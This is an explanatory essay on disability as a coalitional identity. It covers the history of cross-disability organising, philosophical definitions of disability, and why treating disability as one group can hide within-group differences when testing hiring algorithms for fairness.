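# Disability and other coalitional identities: differences within the group and what they mean for algorithmic fairness

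## What is a coalitional identity, and what is a fairness category?

A coalitional identity is a group identity whose members share a hardship and a history of organising against it, but no single trait. Disability is the usual example. It covers blindness, diabetes, depression, paraplegia and dyslexia, which have no common cause, symptom or treatment. People with these conditions count as one group largely because employers, schools and public buildings shut them out, and because they campaigned together to change that. A fairness category is a group that people are sorted into so that an algorithm's results can be compared across groups or adjusted. Researchers who check software for discrimination sometimes use disability as a fairness category, and a small invented example shows why that could go wrong.

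Suppose an employer screens applicants with a recorded interview, followed by a timed online test. In the interview, software plays the questions aloud, transcribes the answers, measures speaking pace and the length of pauses, and gives each applicant a score. Three applicants tick the box marked "disabled". The first is deaf and signs, so she may never find out what the questions were, and the software has no speech to transcribe. The second has diabetes. The interview gives him no trouble, but the timed test might if it allows no break to treat low blood sugar. The third stutters. She hears every question and answers well, but the software transcribes her repeated sounds as garbled words and measures her blocks as long pauses.

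Captions and a box for typed answers would greatly help the deaf applicant, and the typed answers might help the woman who stutters. Neither would help the man with diabetes, who needs a pause button. The employer's records use one word for all three. Researchers generally accept that algorithmic systems can affect people with different types of disability in vastly different ways, and *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a review of the field, notes this.

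### A group without a shared trait

Some groups in discrimination statistics are defined by a single attribute that can be looked up, such as workers over forty. A person's date of birth determines whether they belong to that group, and the group exists without anyone having to organise it.

No single fact determines whether someone is disabled in the way that a date of birth determines someone's age. An impairment, such as deafness or a missing limb, is a condition of a person's body or mind. It is distinct from the exclusion that a society attaches to it, such as an interview with no captions. Impairments vary too much to explain what makes the people who have them a group. Simi Linton, a disability scholar and activist, looked for the explanation in the exclusion. Linton's essay in Davis's *The Disability Studies Reader* (2006) describes disability as a marker of identity that activists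 and scholars have used to build a coalition. The coalition includes people with significant impairments, people whose behaviour or anatomy others mark as deviant, and people merely suspected of having a condition such as AIDS, who may have no impairment at all. In Linton's account, common social and political experience binds them.

"Print disability" is a category for people who cannot read printed material. It includes blind people and may include people who are dyslexic or whose hands cannot hold a book open. Their bodies have nothing relevant in common, and the category is based entirely on their exclusion from printed books.

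The example of print disability comes from the scholar Mara Mills and is cited in *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019), a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University on a workshop that brought disability scholars together with AI developers. Whittaker and colleagues define a coalitional identity as one that comes from recognising the social and political circumstances that made a set of people into a group (wording they quote from Linton), rather than from a shared list of symptoms.

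The phrase entered research on machine-learning fairness three years later, when Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) used it in one sentence of *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*. To explain why some groups vary more internally than others, they suggest that the more varied groups are sometimes those whose members united over a hardship to seek change, and they give "coalitional identities like Disability" as the example. They cite the AI Now report and a 2015 book, *Keywords for Disability Studies*. The paper then turns to case studies of race. It later crosses disability with marital status and sex to form groups for an evaluation, but does not return to the idea of a coalition there.

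In *Disability*, Adams, Reiss and Serlin (2015) remark that disability brings together people who may disagree about its definition and about whether the category applies to them. For example, many Deaf people regard deafness as a culture, and whether it is also a disability remains contentious. Members of the group therefore need not share a trait, and some people whom outsiders place in it do not accept the label.

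Disabled people are not the only group with such a history. Wang and colleagues recount that the American category "Asian Pacific Islander" dates from the late 1960s, when activists inspired by the Black civil rights movement sought to unite disparate communities. It includes Hmong, Japanese, Cambodian and Asian Indian people, among others. Such a coalition differs from a leftover category like "Other" on a census form. People in that category have usually never organised as "Others" and may be there only because no listed box fitted them.

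### How a group fairness test works

*Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) defines an axis as a dimension of identity, such as gender, race or disability, and a group as one of the values on an axis, such as women, Black people or disabled people. In the common kind of fairness test, the tester chooses an axis, finds out or guesses each person's group, computes a rate for each group, and compares the rates.

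Wang points out that technical papers often introduce a letter, A, for "the protected attribute (e.g., race or gender)" and then apply the same formula whatever A stands for. Many of the formulas also require A to have exactly two values. Wang and colleagues examined 26 widely cited papers proposing fairness algorithms and found that only 16 had algorithms that could handle more than two groups on an axis. Disability is easily coded as two values, disabled and not disabled, and this is one way that a coalition comes to be treated as a single group.

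Labelling people is harder than the formula suggests. Anyone can become disabled at any time, and Adams, Reiss and Serlin observe that a disability can become more or less severe over time in the same person. A tick on an application form records how someone answered on one day, so it may not describe them later.

Once the tester has labels, they need a rate. The simplest is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. If the interview software invites 400 of 800 non-disabled applicants and 84 of 200 disabled applicants to the next round, the selection rates are 50% and 42%.

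Unlike selection rates, the true positive rate takes into account whether applicants could do the job. It is the share of people deserving the favourable decision who receive it. Suppose 300 of the non-disabled applicants would do the job well and the software invites 240 of them, while 75 of the disabled applicants would do it well and the software invites 57. The true positive rates are 80% and 76%. Somebody has to decide who "deserves" the decision, and in practice that judgement often comes from past records. If earlier managers marked down people who stutter, the records will understate how many of them were good at the work, and the true positive rate will be based on that undercount.

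With two groups, the comparison is one subtraction, 80 minus 76. With more groups, getting a single number requires a rule, and a common choice is the largest gap, which is the highest rate minus the lowest. Wang and colleagues use it to measure fairness, but also illustrate its weakness. The largest gap is 0.7 for three groups with true positive rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and it is still 0.7 if the middle group's rate rises to 0.6.

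The best-known threshold for such comparisons is the four-fifths rule, from the hiring guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. Under this rule, enforcement agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate (EEOC, 2024). In the example, the software passes because 42% is 84% of 50%. If it had invited 76 disabled applicants instead of 84, their rate would have been 38%, which is 76% of 50%, and it would have failed.

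The four-fifths rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference in selection rates can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people. The second exception matters for small groups. If two deaf people apply and neither gets an interview, their selection rate is zero, but two applicants are too few to show much.

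The guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule cover race, sex and ethnic group, and they expressly do not apply to the duties concerning disability in sections 501, 503 and 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. A tester who applies the four-fifths threshold to disabled applicants therefore does so by analogy. The rule involves pooling even for the groups it covers, since the list of groups for which employers must keep records has a single entry for Asians, "including Pacific Islanders".

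The rule's legal standing is also in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unlawful because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own regulations. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the proposal as under White House review. An auditor can still divide one selection rate by another and treat a ratio below 80% as a rough warning sign.

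### Differences inside the group

The software in the example passed, with invitation rates of 42% against 50%. The 42% would be the same whether the 84 invitations were spread proportionally across applicants with every kind of impairment or none went to a person who stutters. Whether this matters depends on how much the group's members differ in ways relevant to the decision.

Such differences are called within-group heterogeneity. Wang and colleagues define a group as homogeneous when a model does best by treating every member the same way, and heterogeneous to the extent that this fails. To make the idea more concrete, they borrow the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's criterion that patterns found in the majority may be invalid for a minority. Hardt (2014), in *How big data is unfair*, was writing about minorities within a whole population. Wang and colleagues apply the criterion to a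 minority within one group, usually called a subgroup.

Hardt's example is a social network that tries to sort real user names from fake ones. Among white Americans, a unique name is a typical sign of a fake account. In some ethnic groups, real names are far more diverse, and a unique name is ordinary. A feature can even be associated with one outcome in the general population and the opposite outcome in a minority. The overall error rate doesn't reveal these problems. Hardt notes that a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time might be wrong on half of all ethnic names and right on everything else, as would happen if those names made up a tenth of the total.

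The interview software could fail in the same way. Suppose long pauses predict poor preparation for most applicants, including the man with diabetes, but not for the woman who stutters. For a deaf applicant who answers through an interpreter, pauses mostly reflect how long interpreting takes. The pattern would then hold for a large part of the category "disabled" but not for the rest. If a typed questionnaire with no time limit replaced the interview, these differences might no longer matter. How heterogeneous the category is therefore depends on the task.

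A group's coalitional origin gives a reason to expect that it will be heterogeneous, since people who joined forces over a hardship had no need to resemble each other in anything else. Wang and colleagues claim only that such groups are "sometimes" heterogeneous, and the caution seems right, because a category's origin can mislead. The census category "Other" was created for people who didn't fit elsewhere, but it became close to an ethnic group. In the 2000 US census, 97% of the people who ticked "Other" for race also ticked "Hispanic" for origin, according to research that they cite. Disability probably is as diverse as its origin suggests. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, call it especially internally diverse, and argue that fairness methods may fail there because they typically assume that people fall into neat categories. How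 diverse it is for a particular decision still needs to be measured.

This kind of heterogeneity is different from intersectionality, the idea that discrimination along several axes at once can differ from the sum of its parts. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989 to describe how the laws on race and sex discrimination both failed to capture what happened to Black women. The deaf applicant and the applicant with diabetes differ only in their disability. In practice, heterogeneity and intersectionality occur together, because people with disabilities also differ in race, class and gender. Whittaker and colleagues stress that these differences give people with the "same" disability very different lives. Wang and colleagues think that the two may call for similar technical treatment, though socially they have little in common.

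There are still good reasons to keep a single label. Linton's reason is political. One name gives disabled people unity and a basis for activism, even if they are not alike. Wang adds a practical reason. Whether anyone measures a form of discrimination often depends on how easy it is to measure, so forcing disability into a test built for race can bring it attention it would not otherwise get. A crude figure for disabled applicants may be much better than none. But the label was not designed to summarise how one piece of software treats a deaf woman, a man with diabetes and a woman who stutters, which is how an employer who reads "42%" is using it.

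## How did people with very different conditions come to count as one group?

Scientists, rather than disabled people, first put blindness, epilepsy and a missing leg into one category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disability*, no general concept of disability existed until nineteenth-century thinkers began sorting variations in human form and function into the normal and the abnormal. Members of the new category had in common only that other people had judged them to differ from a norm. Writers could then generalise about "the disabled", and later about "their impairments".

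People with different disabilities were counted as one group, but many in the United States organised by diagnosis, in bodies such as the National Federation of the Blind and the National Association of the Deaf. In *Toward a Politics of Disability*, the political scientist Harlan Hahn (1985) partly blamed medicine for this division. Doctors treat blindness and paralysis as separate problems, and Hahn argued that this encouraged separate organisations and held back a unified political movement.

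### Mixed classrooms and the first joint groups

The sociologist Richard Scotch (1989), in *Politics and Policy in the History of the Disability Rights Movement*, traces the American movement partly to special education classes and rehabilitation agencies, which often lumped together students who had trouble speaking, students who had trouble walking and students with cognitive impairments. Scotch thinks this was a poor way to provide services, but that it helped people see themselves as one group. Institutions had mixed people in this way since the asylums of the Middle Ages, so mixing alone cannot explain why a movement appeared in the 1960s. Scotch gives most of the credit to the Black civil rights movement and the other protest movements of the time, which supplied the tactics and the idea that exclusion was political.

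Judy Heumann, who was paraplegic after polio, sued in 1970 when officials refused her a teaching certificate because of her disability. She then founded Disabled in Action with about eighty people who had a variety of impairments, many of whom she knew from summer camps for disabled children. By the spring of 1972 the group had 1,500 members in several cities. In Berkeley, Ed Roberts and other severely disabled students started a support programme on campus in 1970 and took it into the city two years later as the Center for Independent Living. They held that disabled people knew their own needs best and should therefore run the programmes meant for them.

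These were cross-disability organisations, which included people with different kinds of impairment. Activists came to care more about who controlled an organisation than about which diagnosis it served, and distinguished organisations *of* disabled people from organisations *for* them. In the mid-1970s an informal network of about 150 activists became the American Coalition of Citizens with Disabilities (ACCD), with about 65 affiliated groups. Reese Robrahn of the American Council of the Blind recalled that acting together gave them "a much louder, stronger voice".

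Members' interests could still conflict. Scotch's example is the curb cut, the small ramp from pavement to street. Wheelchair users need it, but it may make crossing the road harder for blind people.

### The Section 504 occupation

American law defined disabled people as one protected group before most of them had organised together. In 1972 two members of Congress tried to add disability to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They failed, partly because supporters of Black civil rights feared it would divert attention and money from their cause. A year later, liberal senators copied language from civil rights law into the Rehabilitation Act. This clause, Section 504, barred any programme receiving federal money from discriminating against an "otherwise qualified handicapped individual". Activists had little to do with drafting it. According to Scotch, groups such as Disabled in Action cared more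 at the time about extending benefits and services to severely disabled people.

Section 504 had little effect without regulations defining who counted as handicapped and what counted as discrimination. One court had ruled that a bus driver who stopped for a wheelchair user and opened the doors had not discriminated, even though the passenger could not get up the steps. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) drafted regulations and then delayed them for years. In 1977 the new Carter administration began considering changes, and the list grew to about twenty. In *Short History of the 504 Sit-in*, Kitty Cone, one of the organisers, recalls that the list included whether to cover alcoholics and drug addicts, so the dispute was partly about who belonged to the group.

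ACCD demanded that HEW issue the regulations unchanged by 4 April. Cone thought this a brilliant tactic because activists would not have to respond to a weakened text issue by issue. The demand probably helped the coalition too, since officials could not satisfy one group at another's expense.

When the deadline passed, protesters began sit-ins at HEW offices around the country. Most ended quickly, but the one in San Francisco lasted until 30 April, with up to 200 people sleeping on the floors of a federal building. The occupiers had many kinds of impairment and came from different racial and social backgrounds. Roberts told them that people with more severe intellectual disabilities were joining the struggle for the first time. *The 504 Protests and the Black Panther Party* (Disability Social History Project, 2021) identifies Dennis Billups, a 24-year-old Black man who had been blind from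 birth, as the protest's spiritual leader. Brad Lomax, a Black Panther with multiple sclerosis, took part with his attendant, Chuck Jackson, who also helped other occupiers, and the Panthers brought hot meals.

The occupiers sent a delegation to Washington, where Senator Alan Cranston put the administration's objections to them and a different member answered each one. Frank Bowe, ACCD's deaf director, spoke last. HEW's secretary, Joseph Califano, signed the regulations on 28 April, almost unchanged.

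Cone describes a change in how the participants understood themselves. Earlier, she would have said she could not attend an inaccessible university because she couldn't walk. The regulations treated people with disabilities as facing discrimination "as a class, irrespective of diagnosis". Her account is an organiser's recollection and covers a few hundred people at most. Scotch estimated in 1989 that fewer than 100,000 disabled Americans belonged to organisations working for their rights, and that perhaps a few thousand were regularly active. Estimates at the time put the number of disabled Americans at 36 to 40 million, so under 0.3% of them belonged to such organisations.

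### The British social model

British activists defined the group differently. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS) grew out of a letter that Paul Hunt, who had lived in a residential institution, sent to the *Guardian* in 1972. It had only about fifty members at any one time, but the disability scholar Colin Barnes (2019), in *Understanding the Social Model of Disability*, considers it the most influential organisation in the history of the social model.

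UPIAS set out its position most fully in an argument with the Disability Alliance, a rival federation that campaigned for a state income for disabled people. The two groups met in November 1975, and the Alliance's speakers included the sociologist Peter Townsend. Their *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976) contains a summary of the meeting and a commentary by each side. UPIAS argued that physically impaired people were poor because employers did not hire them on equal terms, and that this exclusion was tied to segregated schools, unusable transport and unsuitable housing. It saw poverty as a symptom of this exclusion, so a campaign for benefits alone would leave the cause in place. It also argued that such a campaign needed only a few experts, while changing how society was organised would need a mass movement of disabled people.

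The argument depended on the distinction between impairment and disability, and UPIAS defined both terms. *Impairment* meant lacking all or part of a limb, or having a defective limb, organ or mechanism of the body. *Disability* meant the disadvantage or restriction caused by a society that excludes people with physical impairments by taking little or no account of them. Scholars later called this view the social model, in contrast to a medical model that traces the disadvantage to the person's body.

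The definition gave people with different impairments a reason to act together. UPIAS accepted that society excluded some people more than others. People with glasses were probably no poorer than anyone else, while people who were blind or deaf or used wheelchairs faced much more exclusion. But UPIAS insisted that the same society disabled them all, so their disability had a single cause, whatever the type or degree of impairment.

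Townsend asked how anyone would decide who received what income if nobody could assess the degree of a person's disability. The UPIAS speakers replied that disablement was not a question of degree. They had reason to distrust assessment, which in their experience meant professionals who came with tape measures and means tests. But Townsend's question was fair, because we can't tell from a shared cause how much each person loses or what would help them.

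The two organisations also chose their members differently. The Alliance included organisations concerned with blindness, mental illness and intellectual disability, as well as Age Concern, a charity for older people. About thirty experts had worked out its proposals before it had a constitution. According to a summary of its *Aims and Policy Statement*, UPIAS offered full membership only to physically impaired people. Able-bodied supporters could join as associates but could not vote, a rule meant to keep decisions in disabled people's hands. People with only an intellectual or psychiatric impairment therefore had a place in the Alliance, a broad coalition led by experts, but not in UPIAS, which was smaller and controlled by disabled people.

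According to the encyclopedia entry *Disability*, some later critics of the social model say that strong versions of it understate the harm that impairment itself can do. Ramps and flexible hours may help someone with severe pain, but the pain remains. Defenders answer that UPIAS never denied such harm and only reserved the word "disability" for exclusion. Other critics doubt that impairment is purely biological. Dyslexia, for example, may count as an impairment only where people are expected to read.

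### Who joined later, and who stands partly outside

UPIAS's wording also began a long habit of treating disability as only physical, which scholars and activists criticised as they worked to broaden the category. In the United States, the Section 504 regulations already covered mental as well as physical impairments. In 1975 Congress passed one law guaranteeing schooling to all disabled children and another expanding services for people with conditions such as intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Scotch notes that parents and service providers did more to promote these two laws than the new disability rights groups did.

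The category also grew when people's expectations changed. In *Toward the Necessary Universalizing of a Disability Policy*, the sociologist Irving Zola (1989) cites surveys in which the share of American children with an activity-limiting chronic condition rose from 1.8% in 1960 to 3.8% in 1981. Some of the rise may be because more small babies survived, but Zola suspects that much of it came from parents, teachers and doctors looking for learning difficulties that earlier generations had missed. By the mid-1980s, learning disabilities, including dyslexia, were the fastest-growing kind of disability on college campuses.

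By 1989, laws against disability discrimination covered people with HIV, but Scotch found few signs of an alliance between disability rights groups and the gay rights movement. Many disability groups were wary of associating with people who might be even more stigmatized than their own members. Groups concerned about AIDS did support the bill that became the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

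Many people counted as disabled by law or in statistics have never seen themselves as part of the coalition, including some Deaf people who regard deafness as a culture. In 1988, students at Gallaudet, a university for deaf students in Washington, blockaded the campus after its board appointed another hearing president. Within about a week, the university had a deaf president. Scotch treats the protest as a sign of renewed energy in the disability rights movement, but a student could have joined simply because they wanted a Deaf person to run a Deaf institution.

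Older people have little of that separate culture, but many of them also reject the label. They would be valuable allies, because American pensioners have political strength and many of them have impairments. According to Zola, over a third of people need help with basic daily activities by the age of 85. Yet the movement consisted mostly of disabled people of working age. People with chronic illnesses often fit awkwardly into the group because fatigue may be invisible and may come and go, so others may doubt it, and removing barriers may not relieve it.

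### Minority group or human variation

Sociologists and political scientists have described the resulting group in two main ways, and the choice affects where the group ends.

Hahn saw disabled people as a minority facing prejudice, much as racial minorities do. He mainly criticised the economic definition of disability, which equates it with being unable to work. During the Second World War, American employers waived physical examinations and other requirements, and unemployment among disabled people fell. After the war they brought the requirements back, which made it easier to hire returning non-disabled veterans. Hahn concluded that unnecessary job requirements, and not only impairments, had kept disabled people out of work. He wanted researchers to study how people react to visible and permanent characteristics, and he favoured laws against discrimination.

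On this view, who belongs to the group depends on how other people treat them. Someone with a slight limp whom nobody treats differently is at its edge, and someone whose employers wrongly believe they have epilepsy may be inside it. The historian Jeffrey Brune explains in *Minority* that activists and scholars adopted the term "minority" partly to claim civil rights protections and partly to build a more cohesive identity. The preamble to the Americans with Disabilities Act called disabled people "a discrete and insular minority", a phrase borrowed from race law.

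Zola thought that this kind of boundary was a mistake in the long run. About one American in eight had a disability at any given time, but he argued that the entire population was "at risk" of chronic illness and disability. Medicine was also changing who survived. Almost all American soldiers paralysed from the waist down in the First World War died before they got home. Of 2,000 paralysed in the Second, more than 85% were still alive in the late 1960s. Impairments also changed over time. At least a quarter of polio survivors developed new weakness, pain or fatigue 20 to 40 years after the original illness.

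Zola therefore wanted policies for everyone. He feared that special programmes would produce a separate and unequal society. Building in accessibility from the start was also cheap. One estimate put the cost of making a tenth of the flats in a new block accessible at under 1% of construction costs. In a New York programme that adapted existing homes, the needs of some 40% of clients had changed within a couple of years, so a fixed list of disabled people and their requirements would soon have been out of date.

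Scotch and Schriner (1997), in *Disability as Human Variation*, reached a similar position from inside the rights tradition. They agreed that the minority-group model had dominated American policy for 25 years, but proposed an alternative that treats disability as human variation that institutions cannot yet accommodate routinely, but could. On this view, disabled people's difficulties come less from hostility than from a poor fit between their bodies or minds and places built for others. Someone who needs reading glasses has almost no difficulty where opticians are common, but the same eyesight might keep them from skilled work elsewhere.

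A group defined like that shrinks or grows as institutions change, so it has no permanent boundary. This makes it awkward to sort people into disabled and not disabled. The minority-group model gives a clearer reason to do so, since it identifies people who may need protection from prejudice, though a tester still has to find out how others treat them. The two views are compatible, and a sensible policy would probably use both. A recruiter who rejects everyone who discloses epilepsy is discriminating in the way Hahn had in mind, whereas a timed test that a person with diabetes cannot pause may be a barrier without involving any prejudice.

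In *The social meaning of disability*, Jan Grue (2016) describes a tension in grouping different conditions together. Grue observes that disability pride follows the pattern of ethnic-minority and sexual-orientation movements, but medicine still shapes how the public values different illnesses and impairments. People may value a specific condition while the general label "disability" still suggests marginality and stigma. About a billion people count as disabled, so disability policy ought to concern everyone, yet Grue warns that the label makes it look like a special interest. If Grue is right, a person could be proud to be Deaf or autistic and still have good reasons not to tick "disabled" on a form.

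### Who accepts the label

Surveys often don't record whether people consider themselves disabled. The disability questions in the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's large annual survey, cover only difficulty in six areas of daily life, such as seeing or walking. In *Disability and the Identity-to-Politics Link*, the political scientist Joshua Thorp (2024) tried to fill this gap by measuring how strongly disabled Americans identify with disability. He ran two national surveys of disabled people and added data from a pilot for the 2024 American National Election Studies.

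People with the most severe, visible and long-standing impairments identified most strongly as disabled, as did those who received disability benefits or accommodations. This helps to explain why many older people reject the label. Maton (2025), in *Fragility, Division And Exclusion*, a master's thesis on the American movement, reports that about 85% of disabled people acquire their impairment later in life. Many of them have by then spent decades as non-disabled people.

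Political views are more closely tied to identifying with the group than to having an impairment. Earlier researchers, who counted anyone with a functional limitation, found that disabled voters had almost the same party and ideological leanings as everyone else. Thorp found that disabled people who identified more strongly with the group were more liberal, closer to the Democratic Party and more supportive of redistribution. Among strong identifiers, Republicans' views on redistribution were closer to those of Democrats. Thorp suggests that stigma and contact with benefit programmes may make the identity political. But the correlations don't show which came first, since claiming benefits may strengthen a person's identification, and people who already identify as disabled may be more willing to claim.

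Interviews suggest that refusing the label can be deliberate. In a 2002 study by Nick Watson, which Maton cites, the vast majority of the disabled participants rejected disability as part of their identity. In Maton's reading, they wanted others to see them as normal and to avoid the label's bad associations. The study was too small to give a rate for the population, but it shows that people with an obvious impairment may leave the disability box on a form blank because of what they think of the word.

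### Hierarchies and disability justice

The stigma also exists within the coalition. The disputes over addiction and HIV were about whether people with less respectable conditions belonged. Disabled people have ranked each other by respectability, and also by control of organisations. Maton used oral histories, survey data, disability groups' websites and interviews with eight experts, and concludes that rivalry between impairment groups absorbs much of the American movement's attention. The thesis discusses the movement's leadership under the heading "White Women in Wheelchairs". Eight interviews are a thin basis for a claim about a national movement, though Maton's concerns echo older complaints.

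In 2005 Patty Berne, Mia Mingus and a few other disabled activists, many of them queer or people of colour, began to develop those complaints into an approach they called disability justice. They argued that the rights movement had treated disability as a single issue and relied heavily on legal rights, which worked best for people who faced few other obstacles. A right to equal treatment at work does less for someone whom employers also reject because of race, or who lives in an institution and cannot apply for jobs. The activists wanted the people most affected by several kinds of exclusion to lead.

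The history of the Section 504 occupation gives their argument some support. Susan Schweik (2011), in *Lomax's Matrix*, objects to accounts that present the Black Panthers as generous outsiders who fed a disability protest. Lomax was both a Panther and a disability activist. In 1975, two years before the sit-in, he proposed to Roberts a Panther-sponsored Center for Independent Living in East Oakland, because the Berkeley centre was not reaching disabled people there. It opened in a storefront with a staff of two and closed fairly soon. The Berkeley centre's receptionist later said that her colleagues had not understood the community they were trying to serve. Johnnie Lacy, a Black disability activist, recalled condescension towards African Americans at the Berkeley centre throughout her time there. The Panthers also showed little commitment to the East Oakland centre, and their newspaper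 never listed it among the party's programmes.

Cross-disability solidarity is one of the ten principles later published by Sins Invalid, the performance project that Berne co-founded, and disability justice activists have not asked for separate movements for each impairment or race. They particularly emphasise including people whom earlier organisers tended to marginalise, such as those with intellectual or psychiatric disabilities or chronic illnesses.

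## What holds the group together if its members share no trait?

The disability justice activists wanted their movement to take more notice of differences among its members. Crenshaw had made a similar argument about identity groups in general. In a 1991 article on violence against women of colour, she wrote that such groups are "in fact coalitions, or at least potential coalitions waiting to be formed". She described race as a coalition of men and women of colour, and also of straight and gay people of colour.

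Few theorists followed this up, according to *Identity Categories as Potential Coalitions* (Carastathis, 2013). Most kept the usual contrast between identity groups, which people join to be with others like themselves, and coalitions, which they form with people unlike themselves because they need allies. Carastathis objects that this contrast overlooks differences within groups. A women's organisation, for example, may ignore the needs of its Black or lesbian members. The singer and activist Bernice Johnson Reagon compared such groups to "barred rooms".

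Carastathis reads Crenshaw's sentence as a claim about what identity groups are, as well as advice to form alliances with other groups. On her reading, a group's members have different and sometimes conflicting experiences, and they count as one group partly because somebody organised them and spoke for them as one. She does not conclude that they have nothing in common.

If Carastathis is right, every identity group is a coalition, and disability is an unusually clear case. But that does not explain where a coalition's boundaries lie. Black people, gay people and blind people have all faced exclusion and could form an alliance, but hardly anyone would call the whole alliance "disabled". Philosophers have tried to work out what separates disability from other coalitions.

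### Definitions based on biology or well-being

The body is the obvious place to look for a shared trait. Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, has suggested, without defending the idea, that a disability might be a pathology serious enough to matter morally or legally. By pathology he means that some part of the body works less well than is statistically normal for the species. This definition might exclude age-related hearing loss, which is so common that it may not be abnormal. It might also include the swimmer Michael Phelps, whose unusual build helps him swim but puts him at higher risk of heart problems, though nobody thinks of him as disabled.

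Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu define disability without reference to pathology, as a stable physical or psychological property that significantly reduces a person's well-being in their circumstances, not counting harm from other people's prejudice. The encyclopedia entry *Disability* points out that this excludes anyone whose condition is harmful only because of prejudice. Someone whose facial scar harms them only because prejudiced employers turn them away would not be disabled, and neither would a wheelchair user whose life is no worse for using one. Many disabled people would find that odd, since they call themselves disabled and say their lives are as good as anyone's.

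### Elizabeth Barnes and the movement's rules

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes proposed in *The Minority Body* (2016) that the coalition itself defines the category. She wanted a definition that gets the clear cases right, doesn't assume that disability is bad, and explains without circularity what disabilities have in common. She limited it to physical disability. A person is physically disabled in a given context if and only if:

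- they are in some bodily state, and
- the rules that the disability rights movement uses for judgements of solidarity place that state among the physical conditions for which it seeks justice.

In her *Precis of The Minority Body*, Barnes explains that a disabled person's body must really be a certain way, but that social factors make such different bodies into one kind.

She suspects that the rules work by counting features, none of which is necessary, and that a condition qualifies as a disability if it has enough of them. Her open-ended list has nine: stigma and prejudice, other people's view of the condition as unusual, difficulty with daily tasks, chronic pain, barriers to public spaces, barriers to employment, shame, a need for mobility aids or assistive technology, and a need for medical care. Deafness and multiple sclerosis can then both be disabilities even if they share only a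 few of these features.

On this definition, people can be disabled without joining the movement or accepting its label, which is an advantage because few ever joined. Activists can also be wrong about who is disabled, because the definition depends on the movement's rules for including people, not on what activists say. If some activists leave out people with HIV through prejudice, although their reasons for including others apply equally to HIV, people with HIV are still disabled.

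But the rules might also be bad. In *Review of Elizabeth Barnes' The Minority Body*, Lim notes that the early movement relied on narrow civil rights arguments about independent living and integration, and left some conditions out. Lim doubts that Barnes's account provides any standard for calling such rules biased. UPIAS, for example, gave full membership only to people with physical impairments, and it could have applied that rule with perfect consistency.

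Lim (2018), in *Disabilities Are Also Legitimately Medically Interesting Constraints on Legitimate Interests*, adds that the rules could also let in too many people. By Lim's count, being Black and being gay each have six of the nine features. Myopia also has six, though that count seems high, since hardly anyone thinks short-sighted people are unusual. Barnes could answer that some features count more than others, but she does not say which. If the movement's founders had included Black and gay people from the start, applying its rules correctly would make being Black a disability.

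Barnes answers the worry that the movement's rules could be different by tying the definition to the actual movement's current rules. Philosophers call this rigidifying. When we imagine a world whose movement fights for different people, we should still use our own movement's rules to decide who is disabled there.

Jenkins and Webster (2020), in *Disability, Impairment, and Marginalised Functioning*, test this reply by imagining a world where society discriminates against people born with an impairment but not against people who acquire one, and where the movement fights only for the first group. Barnes has to say that people with acquired impairments in that world are disabled, because our movement would include them. Jenkins and Webster find it odd to give our rules priority over those of the people who live there.

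They also raise a dilemma. If the movement's judgements track something disabled people already share, that shared thing should be the definition. If the judgements track nothing and simply decide who counts as disabled, the category looks arbitrary, because the rules could easily have been different. Barnes accepts that the rules decide this, because she thinks nobody has found anything suitable for them to track. In 2018 she conceded that her account has a problem of this sort. Tying the definition to the movement's actual, present rules also doesn't help someone whom those rules wrongly leave out.

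### Lim's legitimate interests

Lim keeps the movement in the definition but takes away its sole authority. On Lim's account, a person is disabled in a context if and only if:

- they are in some state, which may be mental as well as physical;
- the state constrains their legitimate interests in that context;
- people there regard it as a subject of legitimate medical interest; and
- the movement's rules place it among the traits for which it seeks progress and change.

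Anosmia, the loss of the sense of smell, shows how Barnes's and Lim's accounts differ. It attracts little stigma and limits few opportunities, so it has few of Barnes's nine features. But it constrains people, who may not notice a gas leak, and doctors study it. Lim thinks it may therefore be a disability, and says the same of polycystic ovary syndrome. Infertility is a harder case. Barnes thinks it would be strange to tell a woman who never wanted children that she has just discovered she is disabled. On Lim's account, the woman is constrained with respect to biological reproduction, whether or not she minds.

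On this account, the claim by many Deaf people that deafness is not a disability can also be read sympathetically, as a dispute over which interest is at stake. If people have a legitimate interest in hearing, deafness constrains it, but if the interest is in social communication, signers may already have what they need, at least among other signers.

On Lim's account, parents, partners and carers help to identify constraints, which matters for people who cannot speak for themselves. But the account depends heavily on the word "legitimate". American psychiatry's diagnostic manual once listed homosexuality as a disorder, so medical interest alone would not rule out homosexuality as a disability. *Disability* also questions why a condition that constrains someone's legitimate interests and legitimately concerns medicine should fail to be a disability merely because the movement's rules omit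 it.

### Howard and Aas on perceived impairment

Dana Howard and Sean Aas (2018) think the movement's judgements do track something, namely a kind of treatment. Their account, which is close to the older social model, has four conditions:

- the person is in some bodily or psychological state;
- people in that society regularly assume that the state involves an impairment, meaning a dysfunction that limits a major life activity;
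- the dominant ideology takes this supposed impairment to explain why it is appropriate to pity, stigmatise and exclude such people; and
- all this actually helps to explain why the person is excluded or marginal.

These conditions separate disability from race and sexual orientation better than a count of features does, because they specify the belief behind the exclusion. Someone who loses work because a harmless condition looks like a serious illness is disabled on this account, even though society is mistaken about the impairment.

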